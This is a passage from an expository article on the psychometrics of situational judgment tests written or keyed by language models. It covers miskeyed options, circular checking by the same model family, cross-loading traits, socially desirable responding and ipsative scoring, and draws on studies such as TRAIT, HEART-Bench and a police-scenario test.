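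Li and colleagues suggest instead that scenarios and questionnaires measure partly different things, such as knowledge of when a trait is useful. That may be true, but it should affect all five facets, so it does not explain why self-consciousness did so much better than compliance. Their criterion data also leave some doubt about the compliance items. Among 130 students, compliance correlated −.50 with aggression when measured by the questionnaire, but only −.16 when measured by the scenarios. The correlations with psychopathy were similar (−.34 and −.31).

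The doctoral students' ratings would have predicted these results poorly. They gave the points for openness to ideas their highest rating and those for self-consciousness a middling one, yet self-consciousness had a much higher correlation with the questionnaire. The comparison is loose, because the students rated items written by ChatGPT-5, facet by facet, while the 443 adults answered items written by GPT-4.

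In an older experiment, researchers also kept only some of the items a model wrote. For *Creating a Psychological Test in a Few Seconds*, Krumm, Thiel and colleagues had a February 2023 version of ChatGPT write 11 items on gregariousness and compared them with human-written ones in a sample of 419 people. A statistical model with gregariousness as the common factor fitted the 11 items poorly, but the fit was acceptable after the researchers cut the set to eight. According to Li and colleagues, the shorter version correlated .64 with self-reported gregariousness, compared with .69 for the human-written test. Its internal consistency was higher (.82 against .68).

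Dropping three of 11 items is routine in test development, but it means that respondents' data were used to correct the generator's work. It also makes the final figures slightly too favourable, because of the same overfitting that affects empirical keys.

Li and colleagues also describe a study by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who used several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, to write scenarios for the six HEXACO traits. Overall, the items were about as consistent and as closely related to questionnaires as human-written ones, but items for extraversion and conscientiousness did better than those for honesty-humility, emotionality, agreeableness and openness. Compliance is a facet of agreeableness in the Big Five, so two studies suggest that models have trouble with this area. Li and colleagues think such traits are harder to turn into behaviour because they are complex and depend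 on social context. Whether to give way in an argument does depend heavily on who is right, and a short scenario seldom makes that clear.

The model that writes an item can also mark which answer is correct, instead of which answers are high or low on a trait. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of five tests about understanding and managing emotions, including the correct answers. Across five studies, 467 people took an original test and its new version. The original and new tests were equally difficult, and people's scores on them correlated at .46.

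Before ChatGPT-4 wrote these keys, it attempted the original items, and the researchers gave it the right answers to those it got wrong. The original keys came from experts or from theories of emotion and conflict, so the new ones partly extend those sources. By contrast, TRAIT's prompt for writing options contained only the name of the trait and the question.

### Models as judges

If human judges are expensive and individually unreliable, a developer may want other models to check the labels. Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues provide the best evidence for this approach in *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*. They gave five chatbots from 2024 a German teamwork test with 12 situations and 48 options. During the test's development, 109 consultants with an average of 16 years' experience had rated how effective each option was. The answer key was not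 public, so the chatbots could not have memorised it.

Each chatbot rated every option ten times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The correlations between these averages and the experts' ratings ranged from .78 for Gemini to .87 for Claude. Several generations of newer models have since replaced these chatbots, but these correlations already compare well with those from some human panels. In Legree and colleagues' supervision test, the experts' ratings correlated .72 with the other respondents' ratings.

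The chatbots' correlations with one another ranged from .81 to .98, even higher than their correlations with the experts. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use them as separate judges. If the experts' averages were the truth and two chatbots erred independently, the correlation between the chatbots would be the product of their correlations with the experts. This follows from the Romney and Weller rule that Legree and colleagues relied on. The table gives this product for two pairs.

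| Pair | Correlations with the experts | Expected if errors are independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot and ChatGPT | .80 and .79 | .63 | .98 |
| Claude and Gemini | .87 and .78 | .68 | .92 |

Copilot and ChatGPT both ran on OpenAI's models, so their near-perfect agreement is expected. But Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, also departed from the experts in much the same way. Their ratings still correlate at .78 after we remove what each shares with the experts. Either the chatbots made the same mistakes, or their ratings reflected something that the 109 consultants missed. Either way, a second chatbot added much less independent evidence than a second opinion should.

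In one situation, none of the five chatbots picked the experts' best option in any of their ten runs, while 59% of 276 applicants for pilot training picked it. A developer who polled the chatbots this way would have found that all 50 answers disagreed with the expert key.

Schlegel and colleagues obtained a comparable result with six models, which chose the keyed answer 81% of the time on the five original emotion tests. People in the original validation studies averaged 56%. The full item lists for some of those tests were online, so the models may have seen them in training.

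Both studies ask models what works or what is correct, so neither shows how well a model would judge trait level.

### When one model family does every job

In TRAIT, GPT-4 expanded the questionnaire statements, chose the situations, and wrote and labelled the options. A version of GPT-4 then sorted the items by facet so the researchers could measure how evenly the test covered each trait. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested. If it is wrong about how agreeable people behave, the same error can affect the options, labels, checks and answers, which will then appear consistent with one another.

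A check by the model that wrote the items can look better than a useful check. Suppose 5% of a test's labels are wrong, and the developer can choose between two checkers.

**Invented data: two checkers for a key with 5% wrong labels**

| | Independent checker | Checker that shares the writer's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a right label | 95% | 99% |
| Approves a wrong label | 20% | 90% |
| Overall agreement with the key | 91% | 99% |
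| Wrong labels among those it approves | 1.1% | 4.6% |

The second checker agrees with the key more often but removes hardly any errors. If a developer reported only the agreement, the second checker would seem to provide stronger evidence even though it is the worse check.

A result from Lee and colleagues may reflect this problem. They told four models to act as an assistant with a high or low level of a trait and recorded how often each chose options labelled with that level. GPT-4 averaged 95.2%, GPT-3.5 88.3%, a Mistral model 83.8% and a small Llama 2 model 73.3%. GPT-4 may have done best because the labels reflect its own interpretation of each trait. But it was also the most capable of the four, and Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to capability, showing that a larger Llama 2 model followed the instructions better on average than a smaller one.

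A crossed design could separate the two explanations. Two equally capable models from different developers would each write half of a test, and both would then act out high and low levels of the trait on every item. If each model matched the labels better on the half it wrote, the labels would partly reflect the writer. If one model did better on both halves, capability would be the more likely explanation.

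Separate judges and human audits, the usual reply to the charge of circularity, answer it only partly. A judge from another model family helps less than one would hope, given how closely Claude and Gemini agreed. Human readers are a better safeguard, and the audit of TRAIT rules out the worst case, in which GPT-4 uses the trait words in a sense that people don't share. But people and models have learned many of the same stereotypes, so human judges can approve GPT-4's mistakes, just as a panel of psychologists can agree on a wrong key. Among these studies, those by Krumm, Li and Zhang and their colleagues went further by comparing answers to trait items with respondents' questionnaire scores.

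Their results vouch for the items as measures of people, whereas Lee and colleagues gave TRAIT only to models.

A more thorough human audit would be affordable. Lee and colleagues checked only 200 items because of the cost, and paid their judges at least $15 an hour. If a judge needs 20 seconds per option, reading all 32,000 would take about 178 hours and cost about $2,700 per judge. Reading 100 items per trait would take about 18 hours and cost about $270 per judge. The judges could then have a "neither" button, and the researchers could report the accuracy for each trait.

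## Options keyed the wrong way

An option is miskeyed if its points do not match the trait level of the people who choose it, or if a sound reading of its text would lead to different points. A careful reader can sometimes see the mistake at once. Other mistakes, such as the keying of option D on the presentation item, become clear only from respondents' answers.

### Kinds of miskeying

The simplest mistake is a reversed sign. Suppose a developer writes items for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, and later uses them to measure neuroticism without reversing the points. On the presentation item, the speaker who carries on would get 1 point for self-consciousness, and the speaker who loses his train of thought would get none.

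An option can also have little to do with the trait, yet the key still scores it as high or low. A key that allows only 1 and 0 has no neutral score, which is why TRAIT counts an offer to listen and suggest breathing techniques as low in agreeableness.

Some keys have the wrong number of high options. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 for two high and two low options per item, but at a temperature of 1.1, the highest they tried, one of the seven items had three options worth 1 point. One of the seven items from their simplest prompt had three options worth 0. They attribute the second error to the prompt, which gave example items but no explicit scoring format. On an item with three high options, someone who answers at random averages .75 points instead of .50. The labels are correct but unbalanced if GPT-4 wrote three high responses, whereas a low or neutral response earns a point if it wrote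 two of each and mislabelled one. A short program that counts the labels would catch both items.

According to Li and colleagues, the version of ChatGPT that Krumm and colleagues used sometimes supplied fewer high options than they had requested. It also labelled options as high when the content did not fit, an error that counting the options would not catch.

A key can also be right in one culture and wrong in another. In one of the German self-consciousness items by Mussel and colleagues, you are at a birthday party, sitting at a table of mostly strangers. A guest tells you the host would be very pleased with a short impromptu speech. You can explain to the host that you are reluctant (A), or decline outright because you dislike speaking in front of so many people (B). The German key presumably treats both as signs of self-consciousness.

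Li and colleagues showed a Chinese translation to their seven doctoral students, and all seven rejected the item, objecting to A and B in particular. The researchers explain that in China, going along with such a request protects relationships, face and harmony. A very self-conscious guest might therefore give the speech to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, and score 0, while a guest who refuses may just care less about the norm. This is only the raters' opinion, since nobody compared how self-conscious guests in the two countries answer. The translation may also be partly at fault.

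A person's role can also affect what an answer shows. A trainee nurse who checks every dose with a senior colleague is probably following the rules, but a senior nurse who does the same may be unusually cautious. A key that scores this answer as cautious might fit the senior nurse, but it would overrate the trainee's cautiousness.

### What reversed items do to scores

Suppose a key reverses a share e of the items at random, and a respondent truly chooses a high option on a share p of all items. The respondent earns points by choosing high options on sound items, which make up (1 − e)p of the test, and by choosing low options on reversed items, which make up e(1 − p). The expected score is

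observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The same formula applies if the mistakes affect single options instead of whole items, as long as they are random.

| True rate of high choices | Observed, e = .025 | Observed, e = .10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .025 | .10 |
| .4 | .405 | .42 |
| .8 | .785 | .74 |

Reversed items move all scores towards .50. The gap between the respondents at .4 and .8 shrinks from .40 to .38 or .32, depending on e, the share of items reversed. A respondent who never chooses a high option still scores e, which is 25 points on a test with 1,000 items per trait, like TRAIT, if 2.5% of the items are reversed. A developer who knew e could recover the true rate by computing (observed − e) / (1 − 2e), but an audit provides only a rough estimate of e.

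Keying one item the wrong way lowers reliability far more on a short test than on a long one. The eight self-consciousness items that Li and colleagues gave to people had an alpha of .75, which implies an average correlation of about .27 between items. Scoring one of them backwards would cut alpha to about .56.

A few bad questions can also upset a ranking, especially when most respondents do well. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, give an example from GSM8K, a mathematics test for language models. The model DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original questions and second from the top after reviewers had dealt with the invalid ones. A model that solves every problem loses a point each time the key is wrong, while a weaker model may gain one by making the same mistake as the key. (Some of the invalid questions had other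 faults, such as ambiguous wording.)

### Errors that favour pleasant answers

The formula assumes that mistakes are unrelated to what people choose. That is doubtful if the writer, human or model, tends to give a high label to whatever sounds admirable. In a conscientiousness item, for example, a colleague might ask for help an hour before your own report is due. Dropping everything to help him sounds admirable and might well get a high label, although a very conscientious person could decide to finish the report.

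To cover such cases, let a be the share of a person's truly high choices that the key scores as low, and b the share of their truly low choices that it scores as high:

observed rate = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p)

Here a is the share of a respondent's high choices that the key scores as low, and b is the share of low choices it scores as high. Random mistakes in the key make a and b equal, and the same for everyone. If the key favours pleasant answers, b depends on how much the respondent likes to give them. Two people might both have a true rate of .4 and an a of 0. One is keen to make a good impression and has a b of .30, so she scores .4 + .30 × .6 = .58. The other is blunt and has a b of .05, which gives a score of .43.

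A longer test would not close this gap, because new items from the same writer would contain the same kind of mistake. If the mistakes were random, the two would have the same expected score, and chance differences between them would shrink as the test grew. The bias is especially worrying for language models if their training has taught them to prefer agreeable answers, since a high score could then reflect both that preference and the key's bias.

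### Judges who cannot see the key

The most direct way to check a scoring key is to hide the points and have new judges assign them. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HEART-Bench* for a test of whether language models can tell what a particular fictional character would do. Each question describes a situation and offers four responses, one from the target character and three from other characters. Three experts who had not helped build the test answered 176 of its 673 questions without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed response on 157 questions (89.2%), and two of the three chose it on the other 19. A fourth expert settled the disagreements without changing any of the keys.

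That is a good result, but some keys could still be wrong. If 10 of the 673 keys were wrong, a random sample of 176 would miss all of them about one time in 20. The task also differs from keying a trait item, because the judges matched responses to a character and did not have to say how much of one trait each response shows.

In *HEART-Bench*, four psychology undergraduates answered 150 of the questions using the same material as the models, which included some of the character's memories but no personality profile. They chose the keyed response 80.8% of the time. When readers like these disagree with the key, the reason may be that they know too little about the character, not that the key is wrong.

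A language model can also act as a judge. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), the model receives the situation, the options and the trait each option should express, then rates how well they match, so the check is not blind.

Blind judges should have a "neither" button and come from the population that will take the test. Seven German students would probably have easily reproduced the key to the birthday item.

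### Items that run against the rest

Respondents' answers can reveal mistakes that all the judges share. On a test of one trait, people who score 1 on an item keyed the wrong way should tend to score 0 on the others. Developers usually check for this by correlating each item with the total of the remaining items.

Under a correct key, the correlation between each of the eight self-consciousness items and the total of the other seven would average about .44. If we reverse one item, its correlation becomes −.44 and the average for the other seven falls only to about .40, so the reversed item is easy to spot. The developer has to leave each item out of the total it is compared with, because otherwise the item would correlate partly with itself. For the reversed item, this would change the −.44 to −.23 and make the mistake harder to see.

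Li and colleagues report correlations with the total score for all 40 items that people answered. The lowest was .17, for an item on compliance, so GPT-4 apparently didn't key any whole item backwards. It may still have mislabelled single options, since an item with one doubtful option can correlate fairly well with the total if the other three are keyed correctly. That is a reason to correlate each option with the total separately.

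Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, tried dozens of such statistics on tests whose bad items were already known. The faults included wrong keys, faulty grading, ambiguous wording and content outside the subject. They measured how often each statistic ranked a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one; guessing would give 50%. On three tests for language models, the figure was 79% to 87% for an item's correlation with the rest of the test. It was 86% to 91% for a new statistic, which measures how well each item predicts the others along any curve that never falls.

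These figures are good enough for deciding which items a reviewer should read first, but not for changing a key automatically. Truong and colleagues had experts read the questions that similar statistics flagged on nine tests. At most 84% had a flaw, so even in the best case about one flag in six was a false alarm. On GSM8K, where earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, no single method found all 88.

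Hardy and colleagues note that their statistic cannot distinguish a wrong key from an ambiguous question and is not designed to find items that work differently in different groups. It could therefore miss the birthday item in a mixed sample of mostly Germans. They also note that it may flag good items on a test that deliberately measures several traits. Truong and colleagues show why this can happen. Scores on two correctly keyed items can correlate negatively when the items draw on different traits, or on the same trait in opposite directions.

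A positive correlation with the total score doesn't guarantee that an item is sound. *Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012) describes an exam question that was unfair because teachers had not covered its topic sufficiently, yet it correlated .32 with the total. Keying mistakes that favour pleasant answers are even harder to detect this way, because people who like such answers gain points on all the faulty items, which then correlate with one another. If a developer reverses every item on a scale, all the correlations stay positive, and only an outside measure would expose the error.

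Option curves show at which score levels an item goes wrong. *KernSmoothIRT* (2012) includes a question from an introductory psychology exam whose keyed answer was more popular with weak students than with strong ones. Students with an expected total of 90 chose it least of all. The key may be wrong, or the strong students may have noticed a complication the question's author overlooked. On another question from the same exam, a wrong answer was the most likely choice for everyone with an expected total below about 58, but the best students rejected it. That question was sound, so a popular wrong answer isn't by itself a sign that the key is wrong.

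Curves like these require far more respondents than there are unrelated language models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used a cruder rule for multiple-choice statistics exams, checking by hand every question that at most one model had answered correctly. The check found two wrong keys in a high-school exam, one of which listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions checked were difficult, depended on an image or referred to another question. The rule works less well for trait items, because if every model avoids the supposedly conscientious option, the key may be wrong or the models may really tend not to be conscientious.

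### Respondents who should differ

A developer can also compare people who already differ on the trait, such as the top and bottom thirds on a questionnaire, and see whether the top group chooses the high options more often. This catches reversed and neutral options, including those the judges missed. It can mislead if the groups also differ in something else. For example, if the self-conscious group is younger, an option that appeals to young people will look like a sign of self-consciousness.

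Researchers can save money by replacing the human respondents with personas. Lim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators*, told language models to answer as someone who highly values a trait, and added personal details that might weaken the link between the trait and the answers. For example, an extravert who already has plenty of friends may not agree that he likes attending social events. The researchers simulated 500 such respondents and kept the items whose answers still agreed best with established questionnaires. They then evaluated the selection using human answers, from about 77 people per survey on average. The method's selection ranked in the top 1% of all possible selections for the Big Five, and in the top 13% for two other sets of traits.

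These items were statements for people to rate, not scenarios, but the result suggests that personas can help to screen items. Lim and colleagues also found that giving the personas different levels of the trait worked worse than making them all high and varying the other details, so comparing "high" and "low" personas may be a poor way to check a key.

Simulated respondents may also avoid some answers almost entirely. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares model-generated and human answers to questions with four response categories. The model and human answers largely agreed on which items needed review. On the questions about PCs, however, people used the lowest category in 21.5% of responses and the models in only 0.18%, and on three items the models never used it. If no respondent chooses an option, a developer cannot check whether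 it has been given the right points. On the presentation item, personas might well avoid the embarrassing option of losing one's thread, which is among the most informative about the trait.

### Repairing the key

Before changing any points, somebody has to read the flagged item, because a wrong label needs a different repair from an ambiguous sentence.

If the sign is the only problem, the developer should reverse it. For the eight-item test with one reversed item, that raises alpha from .56 to .75. Dropping the item instead would raise it to about .72, which is only slightly lower, so dropping is safer when nobody can say what the responses mean. But repeatedly dropping items can narrow what the test measures. If the items about parties are dropped and the items about presentations stay, the scale will end up measuring nervousness about presentations. Dropping a single option leaves people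 who chose it without a score on the item, so the developer usually has to write a replacement and collect new answers.

Reversing the key does not help with a neutral option, because it replaces one scoring error with the opposite one. Scoring option D as 1 instead of 0 only changed the presentation item's correlation with the questionnaire from .46 to .45, but giving the option half a point would raise the correlation to .51. Reweighting therefore suits neutral options, although the right weight is harder to estimate than the right sign and is easy to get wrong with a small sample.

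Even reversing items to match a questionnaire can make an invalid test look valid. Suppose a developer gives 100 people 20 items that have nothing to do with a trait, then reverses each item that correlates negatively with a questionnaire. About half the items will correlate negatively by chance. The rekeyed test will correlate about .34 with the questionnaire in those 100 people, but its expected correlation in a new sample is zero.

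A repaired key needs to be tested on new data, because chance can explain some of the improvement in the data used to repair it. Guo and colleagues raised alpha from .74 to .80 by correcting a few expert keys, but they calculated both figures from the students whose answers had exposed the errors. Luck probably explains little of that gain, since they had more than 5,000 students and checked each item's content. Krumm and colleagues chose their final eight items with only 419 respondents, so testing their result on a second sample is more important.

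The new respondents should come from the population that will take the test. If the test is for China, the corrected birthday item should be tried on Chinese respondents. A key corrected using the answers of a few language models should be tried on other models, preferably from different developers.

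## Options that express several traits at once

A scoring key can credit the wrong trait even if it scores every option in the right direction. Suppose a colleague has to go home before finishing a report that is due in the morning, and one option is to stay late and finish it for him. A conscientious person may choose this option because the report has to be done, and an agreeable person may choose it because the colleague needs help. The option is cross-loading, which means that more than one trait affects whether people choose it.

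In the table, both traits are standardised, and each raises the log-odds of staying late by 0.8 per standard deviation.

**Invented data: who stays late to finish the colleague's report**

| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Probability of staying |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | .83 |
| +1 | −1 | .50 |
| −1 | +1 | .50 |
| −1 | −1 | .17 |

A careful but unsympathetic worker has the same expected score as a kind but careless one. Conscientious people do choose the option more often, so it isn't miskeyed, and reversing its points would make the key worse. It would also pass most checks for miskeying, and it will correlate well with the other items if they have the same fault.

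Making a test longer does not separate traits that its items mix. If every item depends equally on two unrelated traits, the total score on a very long test will correlate .71 with each of them. If conscientiousness counts twice as much as agreeableness, the correlations will be .89 and .45. If the developer reports only the .89, the test will appear to be an excellent measure of conscientiousness.

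An option's correlation with a second trait does not prove cross-loading, since the traits may be related. Suppose that conscientiousness and agreeableness correlate .30 in the population, and that an option depends only on conscientiousness, with which it correlates .40. The option will still correlate .40 × .30 = .12 with agreeableness. If its observed correlation with agreeableness is .30 instead, agreeableness probably affects the choice directly.

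### Level is easier to recognise than trait

Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on the options in TRAIT and tested it on 120 Big Five questionnaire statements that were not in its training data. The classifier had to identify the trait each statement expresses and, in a separate task, classify the level expressed as high or low when given the trait.

| | High or low | Which trait |
|---|---|---|
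| Guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Classifier trained on TRAIT | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 100% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with ten examples | 98% | 60% |

The classifier assigned 42 of the 120 statements to the wrong trait. Lee and colleagues emphasise that it still did better overall than GPT-4, and they take this as a sign of TRAIT's quality. But all three rows show that a reader who can easily tell a high level of a trait from a low one may often be unsure which trait is involved. The human audit of TRAIT tested only the level, so it provides little evidence about cross-loading.

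The classifier's errors are only indirect evidence about TRAIT's options, because a short statement such as "I'm outgoing" gives a reader less information than a scenario does. To test the options directly, researchers could show judges an option with its situation, hide the trait's name, and ask which of the eight traits the option expresses.

### Choosing what sounds good

Some people choose an option mainly because others would approve of it, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Finishing a colleague's report sounds admirable, and so do most options that express high conscientiousness, agreeableness or honesty. Someone who wants to make a good impression will therefore score high on all three.

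When answers also reflect a wish for approval, unrelated traits can look related. If two scores each correlate .5 with that wish and have nothing else in common, they will correlate .25 with each other. The wish for approval also makes language models' scores harder to interpret. GPT-4 scores high on conscientiousness and near zero on psychopathy on TRAIT, as a careful and considerate model would, but so would a model that simply picks the most acceptable answer.

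One way to reduce socially desirable responding is to make respondents choose between statements that sound equally good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses 30 pairs of statements matched for desirability, and the model indicates on a seven-point scale which statement fits better. A respondent who only wants to look good then has no reason to prefer either one.

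### One trait per item or one trait per option

Each item in TRAIT and in the test by Mussel and colleagues is scored for a single trait, with two high and two low options. Each trait has its own items, so a respondent can score high on every trait or on none. Other traits can still affect the choice. In TRAIT's item about walks, one of the extraverted answers is to invite a new friend to a mindfulness class, which may also appeal to someone open to new experiences.

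Other tests give each option a different trait. The item about the report might offer a conscientious response, an agreeable one, an extraverted one and so on, and the respondent's choice adds to their score for the matching trait. This shows which tendency is stronger when two conflict, and the developer can try to make all the options equally admirable.

Cross-loading, where one option expresses several traits, distorts more scores when the options in an item each count toward a different trait. If a conscientious person picks the "agreeable" option because it also gets the work done, the agreeableness score gains a point that should have gone to conscientiousness. On a test with separate items for each trait, the same confusion would distort only one score.

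### Scores that add up to a constant

If each of a test's 100 items has one option per trait, everyone's trait scores add up to 100. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. One score can rise only if another falls, so the scores tend to correlate negatively whatever the respondents are like.

To see how negatively, suppose there are k scores, each with variance s², and let r̄ be their average correlation. The variance of their sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. Since the sum is the same for everyone, its variance is zero:

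0 = k s² + k(k − 1) r̄ s²

so r̄ = −1/(k − 1)

With six traits the average correlation between trait scores is −.20, and with two it is −1. Even if careful people in the population also tend to be kind, the correlations between the six trait scores will still average −.20.

The scores' covariances with any outside measure must likewise add up to zero. So if people who choose conscientious options more often tend to perform better at work, choosing at least one other kind of option more often must go with worse performance.

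Ipsative scores describe a person's priorities. An officer who chooses the conscientious option on 50 items and the agreeable one on 10 usually puts procedure before harmony. A second officer who chooses the conscientious option on only 30 items gives procedure less priority than the first does, but he may still be the more conscientious of the two if his other traits are also stronger. An officer who is high on all six traits can get the same scores as one who is low on all six.

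This limitation matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a language model is conscientious enough for a job, but less to someone who wants to know how the model resolves conflicts, for example between following a rule and comforting a distressed person.

### A police test with one option per trait

*Measure what Matters*, by Yost, Jain and colleagues, tests language models that play police officers. Psychologists wrote 20 scenarios, and law enforcement officers reviewed them. Each scenario has six responses, one for each HEXACO trait: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. GPT-4.1 then varied the urgency, the threat, the time of day and other details to produce 4,000 scenarios for about $150.

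The psychologists noticed that some of the new options fitted several traits, which the researchers call trait bleed. To reduce it, they had GPT-4.1 score how well each option fitted its intended trait, from 1 (poor) to 5 (very strong, with no overlap), and rewrite every option that scored below 5.

A psychologist, a patrol officer, a GPT model and a Claude model then rated a sample of the items. The table gives the average trait-fit ratings the researchers report for 30 items.

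| Option for | Human | GPT | Claude | Agreement, human and GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 1.00 |
| Emotionality | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.69 | 1.00 |
| Extraversion | 4.87 | 5.00 | 4.85 | .87 |
| Agreeableness | 4.97 | 4.50 | 4.76 | .53 |
| Conscientiousness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 1.00 |
| Openness | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.89 | 1.00 |

Yost and colleagues label the last column Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, but the numbers appear to be the share of identical ratings. If all the ratings for agreeableness were 4 or 5, the averages imply that GPT gave a 4 on 15 items and the human rating was a 4 on only one. Identical ratings on 16 of the 30 items would give the .53 in the table. Chance alone would produce agreement on half the items, so kappa would be (16/30 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = .07. An older list in the paper's appendix gives .07.

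GPT apparently still rated half of the agreeableness options as having some overlap, even though the procedure was supposed to rewrite any option that scored below 5. The near-perfect ratings for the other traits are hard to interpret because the judges were told which trait each option was meant to express. The researchers also wrote a prompt that hides the intended traits and lets a model divide an option between traits, for example 0.7 for honesty-humility and 0.3 for conscientiousness. Ratings from that prompt would be better evidence of whether the options are distinct.

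Options may also be easy to tell apart mainly because they describe different motives, even though the actions are much the same. In one of the 20 original scenarios, an officer backs into a mailbox and nobody sees it. In all six responses, the officer tells a supervisor or plans to. The honest officer thinks it would be unfair to hide the accident, the anxious one worries about the end of his career, and the conscientious one follows the rules and writes everything down. A judge can easily match these responses to traits. A model told that it is a methodical officer can also pick the option that describes one, much as it would on a questionnaire.

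### What the police scores show

Yost and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, answer 500 of the items as each of 1,504 invented officers, who also filled in a HEXACO questionnaire. An officer's score for a trait was the share of items on which it chose that trait's option. These shares correlated .50 with the questionnaire for extraversion, .34 for openness, .33 for agreeableness, .28 for conscientiousness and .22 for emotionality, but −.12 for honesty-humility. The researchers report that officers sometimes chose the honest option even when their profile lacked the trait, as one would expect if that option usually sounded best.

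In another analysis, with 500 officers, the shares for conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated −.86. The researchers think this reflects a rule-bound style that comes at the expense of warmth. Much of it is arithmetic. In the figures they give for the officers' scores, conscientiousness accounts for 56% of all choices and varies more than any other share, and agreeableness varies the second most. The other four shares vary too little to offset them, so the ordinary correlation between the two could not be weaker than about −.66, whatever the officers were like. (The −.86 is a correlation between ranks, so the comparison is only approximate.)

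Oddly, the officers described as lazy had a higher conscientiousness share, compared with the same model playing no character, than any of the other seven types. The psychologists wrote only reasonable responses, so the lazy officers had no lazy option to choose. The closest option to doing nothing may be waiting outside a burgled shop until backup arrives, as procedure requires. The description may also have failed to make the model lazy, since these officers' questionnaire scores for conscientiousness were fairly high too.

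The researchers also fitted a model that extends the nominal response model from one trait to six. The probability of choosing option k is

Pₖ = exp(cₖ + aθₖ) / Σₕ exp(cₕ + aθₕ)

where θₖ is the officer's level on the trait assigned to option k, cₖ is the option's general popularity, and a is how strongly the item separates officers with different traits. They used 250 officers and 150 items, and took the most common of five answers to each item. On 76% of the items a was above 1, which they regard as good. The main text reports that four of the six traits significantly predicted the choice of the matching option. The detailed results in the appendix list five, all except emotionality.

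These predictions are partly circular, because the researchers estimated the traits from the same choices. The model also cannot detect when an option reflects a second trait, because it assumes that each option depends on only one. If conscientious officers often choose the "agreeable" option, the model will estimate that they are more agreeable.

The model also does not recover the absolute levels of an officer's traits. Adding the same amount to all six traits multiplies every term in the formula by the same number, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. An officer's average level therefore cannot be estimated from the data, and the researchers set it to zero for everyone by assumption.

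Other statistical models can do better with choices of this kind. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (2025) lists several, including the Thurstonian model that *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* uses. In a Thurstonian model, each statement has its own strength and direction. If one statement expresses high conscientiousness and the other low agreeableness, someone high on both traits will prefer the first and someone low on both will prefer the second, so the choice reveals something about the absolute level of the traits.

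### Do separate scores measure separate things?

SJTs for personnel selection often score several qualities separately. Jackson, LoPilato and colleagues (2016), in *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects*, examined three such tests, taken by 2,320, 989 and 7,934 job applicants. Each test had 20 situations, grouped into four or five dimensions, and applicants rated the effectiveness of four responses to each situation.

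The researchers attributed between 48% and 67% of the variation in total scores to a general tendency to score well or badly across the whole test. Only 0.3% to 5.7% came from applicants doing better on some dimensions than on others, and about 2% from differences between situations. Most of the rest was error.

The figure for dimensions is small partly because it comes from total scores, and averaging four dimensions divides the part specific to each by four. In the test with the 5.7% figure, a single-dimension score would contain about 23 parts specific to that dimension for every 67 general parts. But single-dimension scores had alphas of only .19 to .58, so an employer could not rely on them.

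The large general part could come from cross-loading options, but it could also come from real correlations between the qualities or from general knowledge of what employers approve of. All three tests score effectiveness, so a test that scores traits may behave differently. Jackson and colleagues found much larger differences between traits when they reanalysed a student test of three traits by Westring and colleagues.

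In *Assessing distinguishable social skills in medical admission*, Mielke, Breil and colleagues (2022) set out to keep two qualities apart. Agency is the ability to pursue goals and take responsibility, and communion is the ability to maintain good relations with others. After a pilot test gave unclear results, they revised all the situations, and two outside experts matched each situation to one of six qualities. The researchers also checked that no agency situation contained a dilemma about communion, or vice versa. Three experts then rated the level of each response, and each final item offers a low, a medium and a high response on one quality.

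The separation worked in the sense that a two-factor model fitted the data from 1,527 applicants far better than a one-factor model (CFI of .99 against .68). However, the researchers fitted the models to groups of five items, so individual items could still load on both factors.

The two factors correlated −.31. The design did not force this, because each quality has its own 15 items. Among the 575 applicants who filled in questionnaires, self-reported agency and communion were almost unrelated (.05). The next table shows how the test scores correlated with the questionnaire scores.

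| Test score | Self-reported agency | Self-reported communion |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | .10 | −.14 |
| Communion | −.01 | .15 |

The communion score works as intended, although Mielke and colleagues had hoped for a correlation of about .20. The agency score is related at least as strongly to low communion as to high agency. Perhaps the assertive responses also sounded cold, so warm applicants avoided them even when they were assertive. The experts had tried to keep communion out of the agency items, but it seems to have influenced the answers anyway.

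### Rating every option on every trait

The developer can ask judges to rate every option on every trait, without telling them which trait the item is meant to measure. If judges rate each option only on its intended trait, they can't report that it also expresses others.

**Invented data: mean ratings from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), with 3 as neutral**

| Option | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness |
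|---|---|---|
| Finish your colleague's report for him | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Tell him to stay until it is finished | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Check your own figures again | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Send your own figures unchecked | 1.6 | 3.1 |

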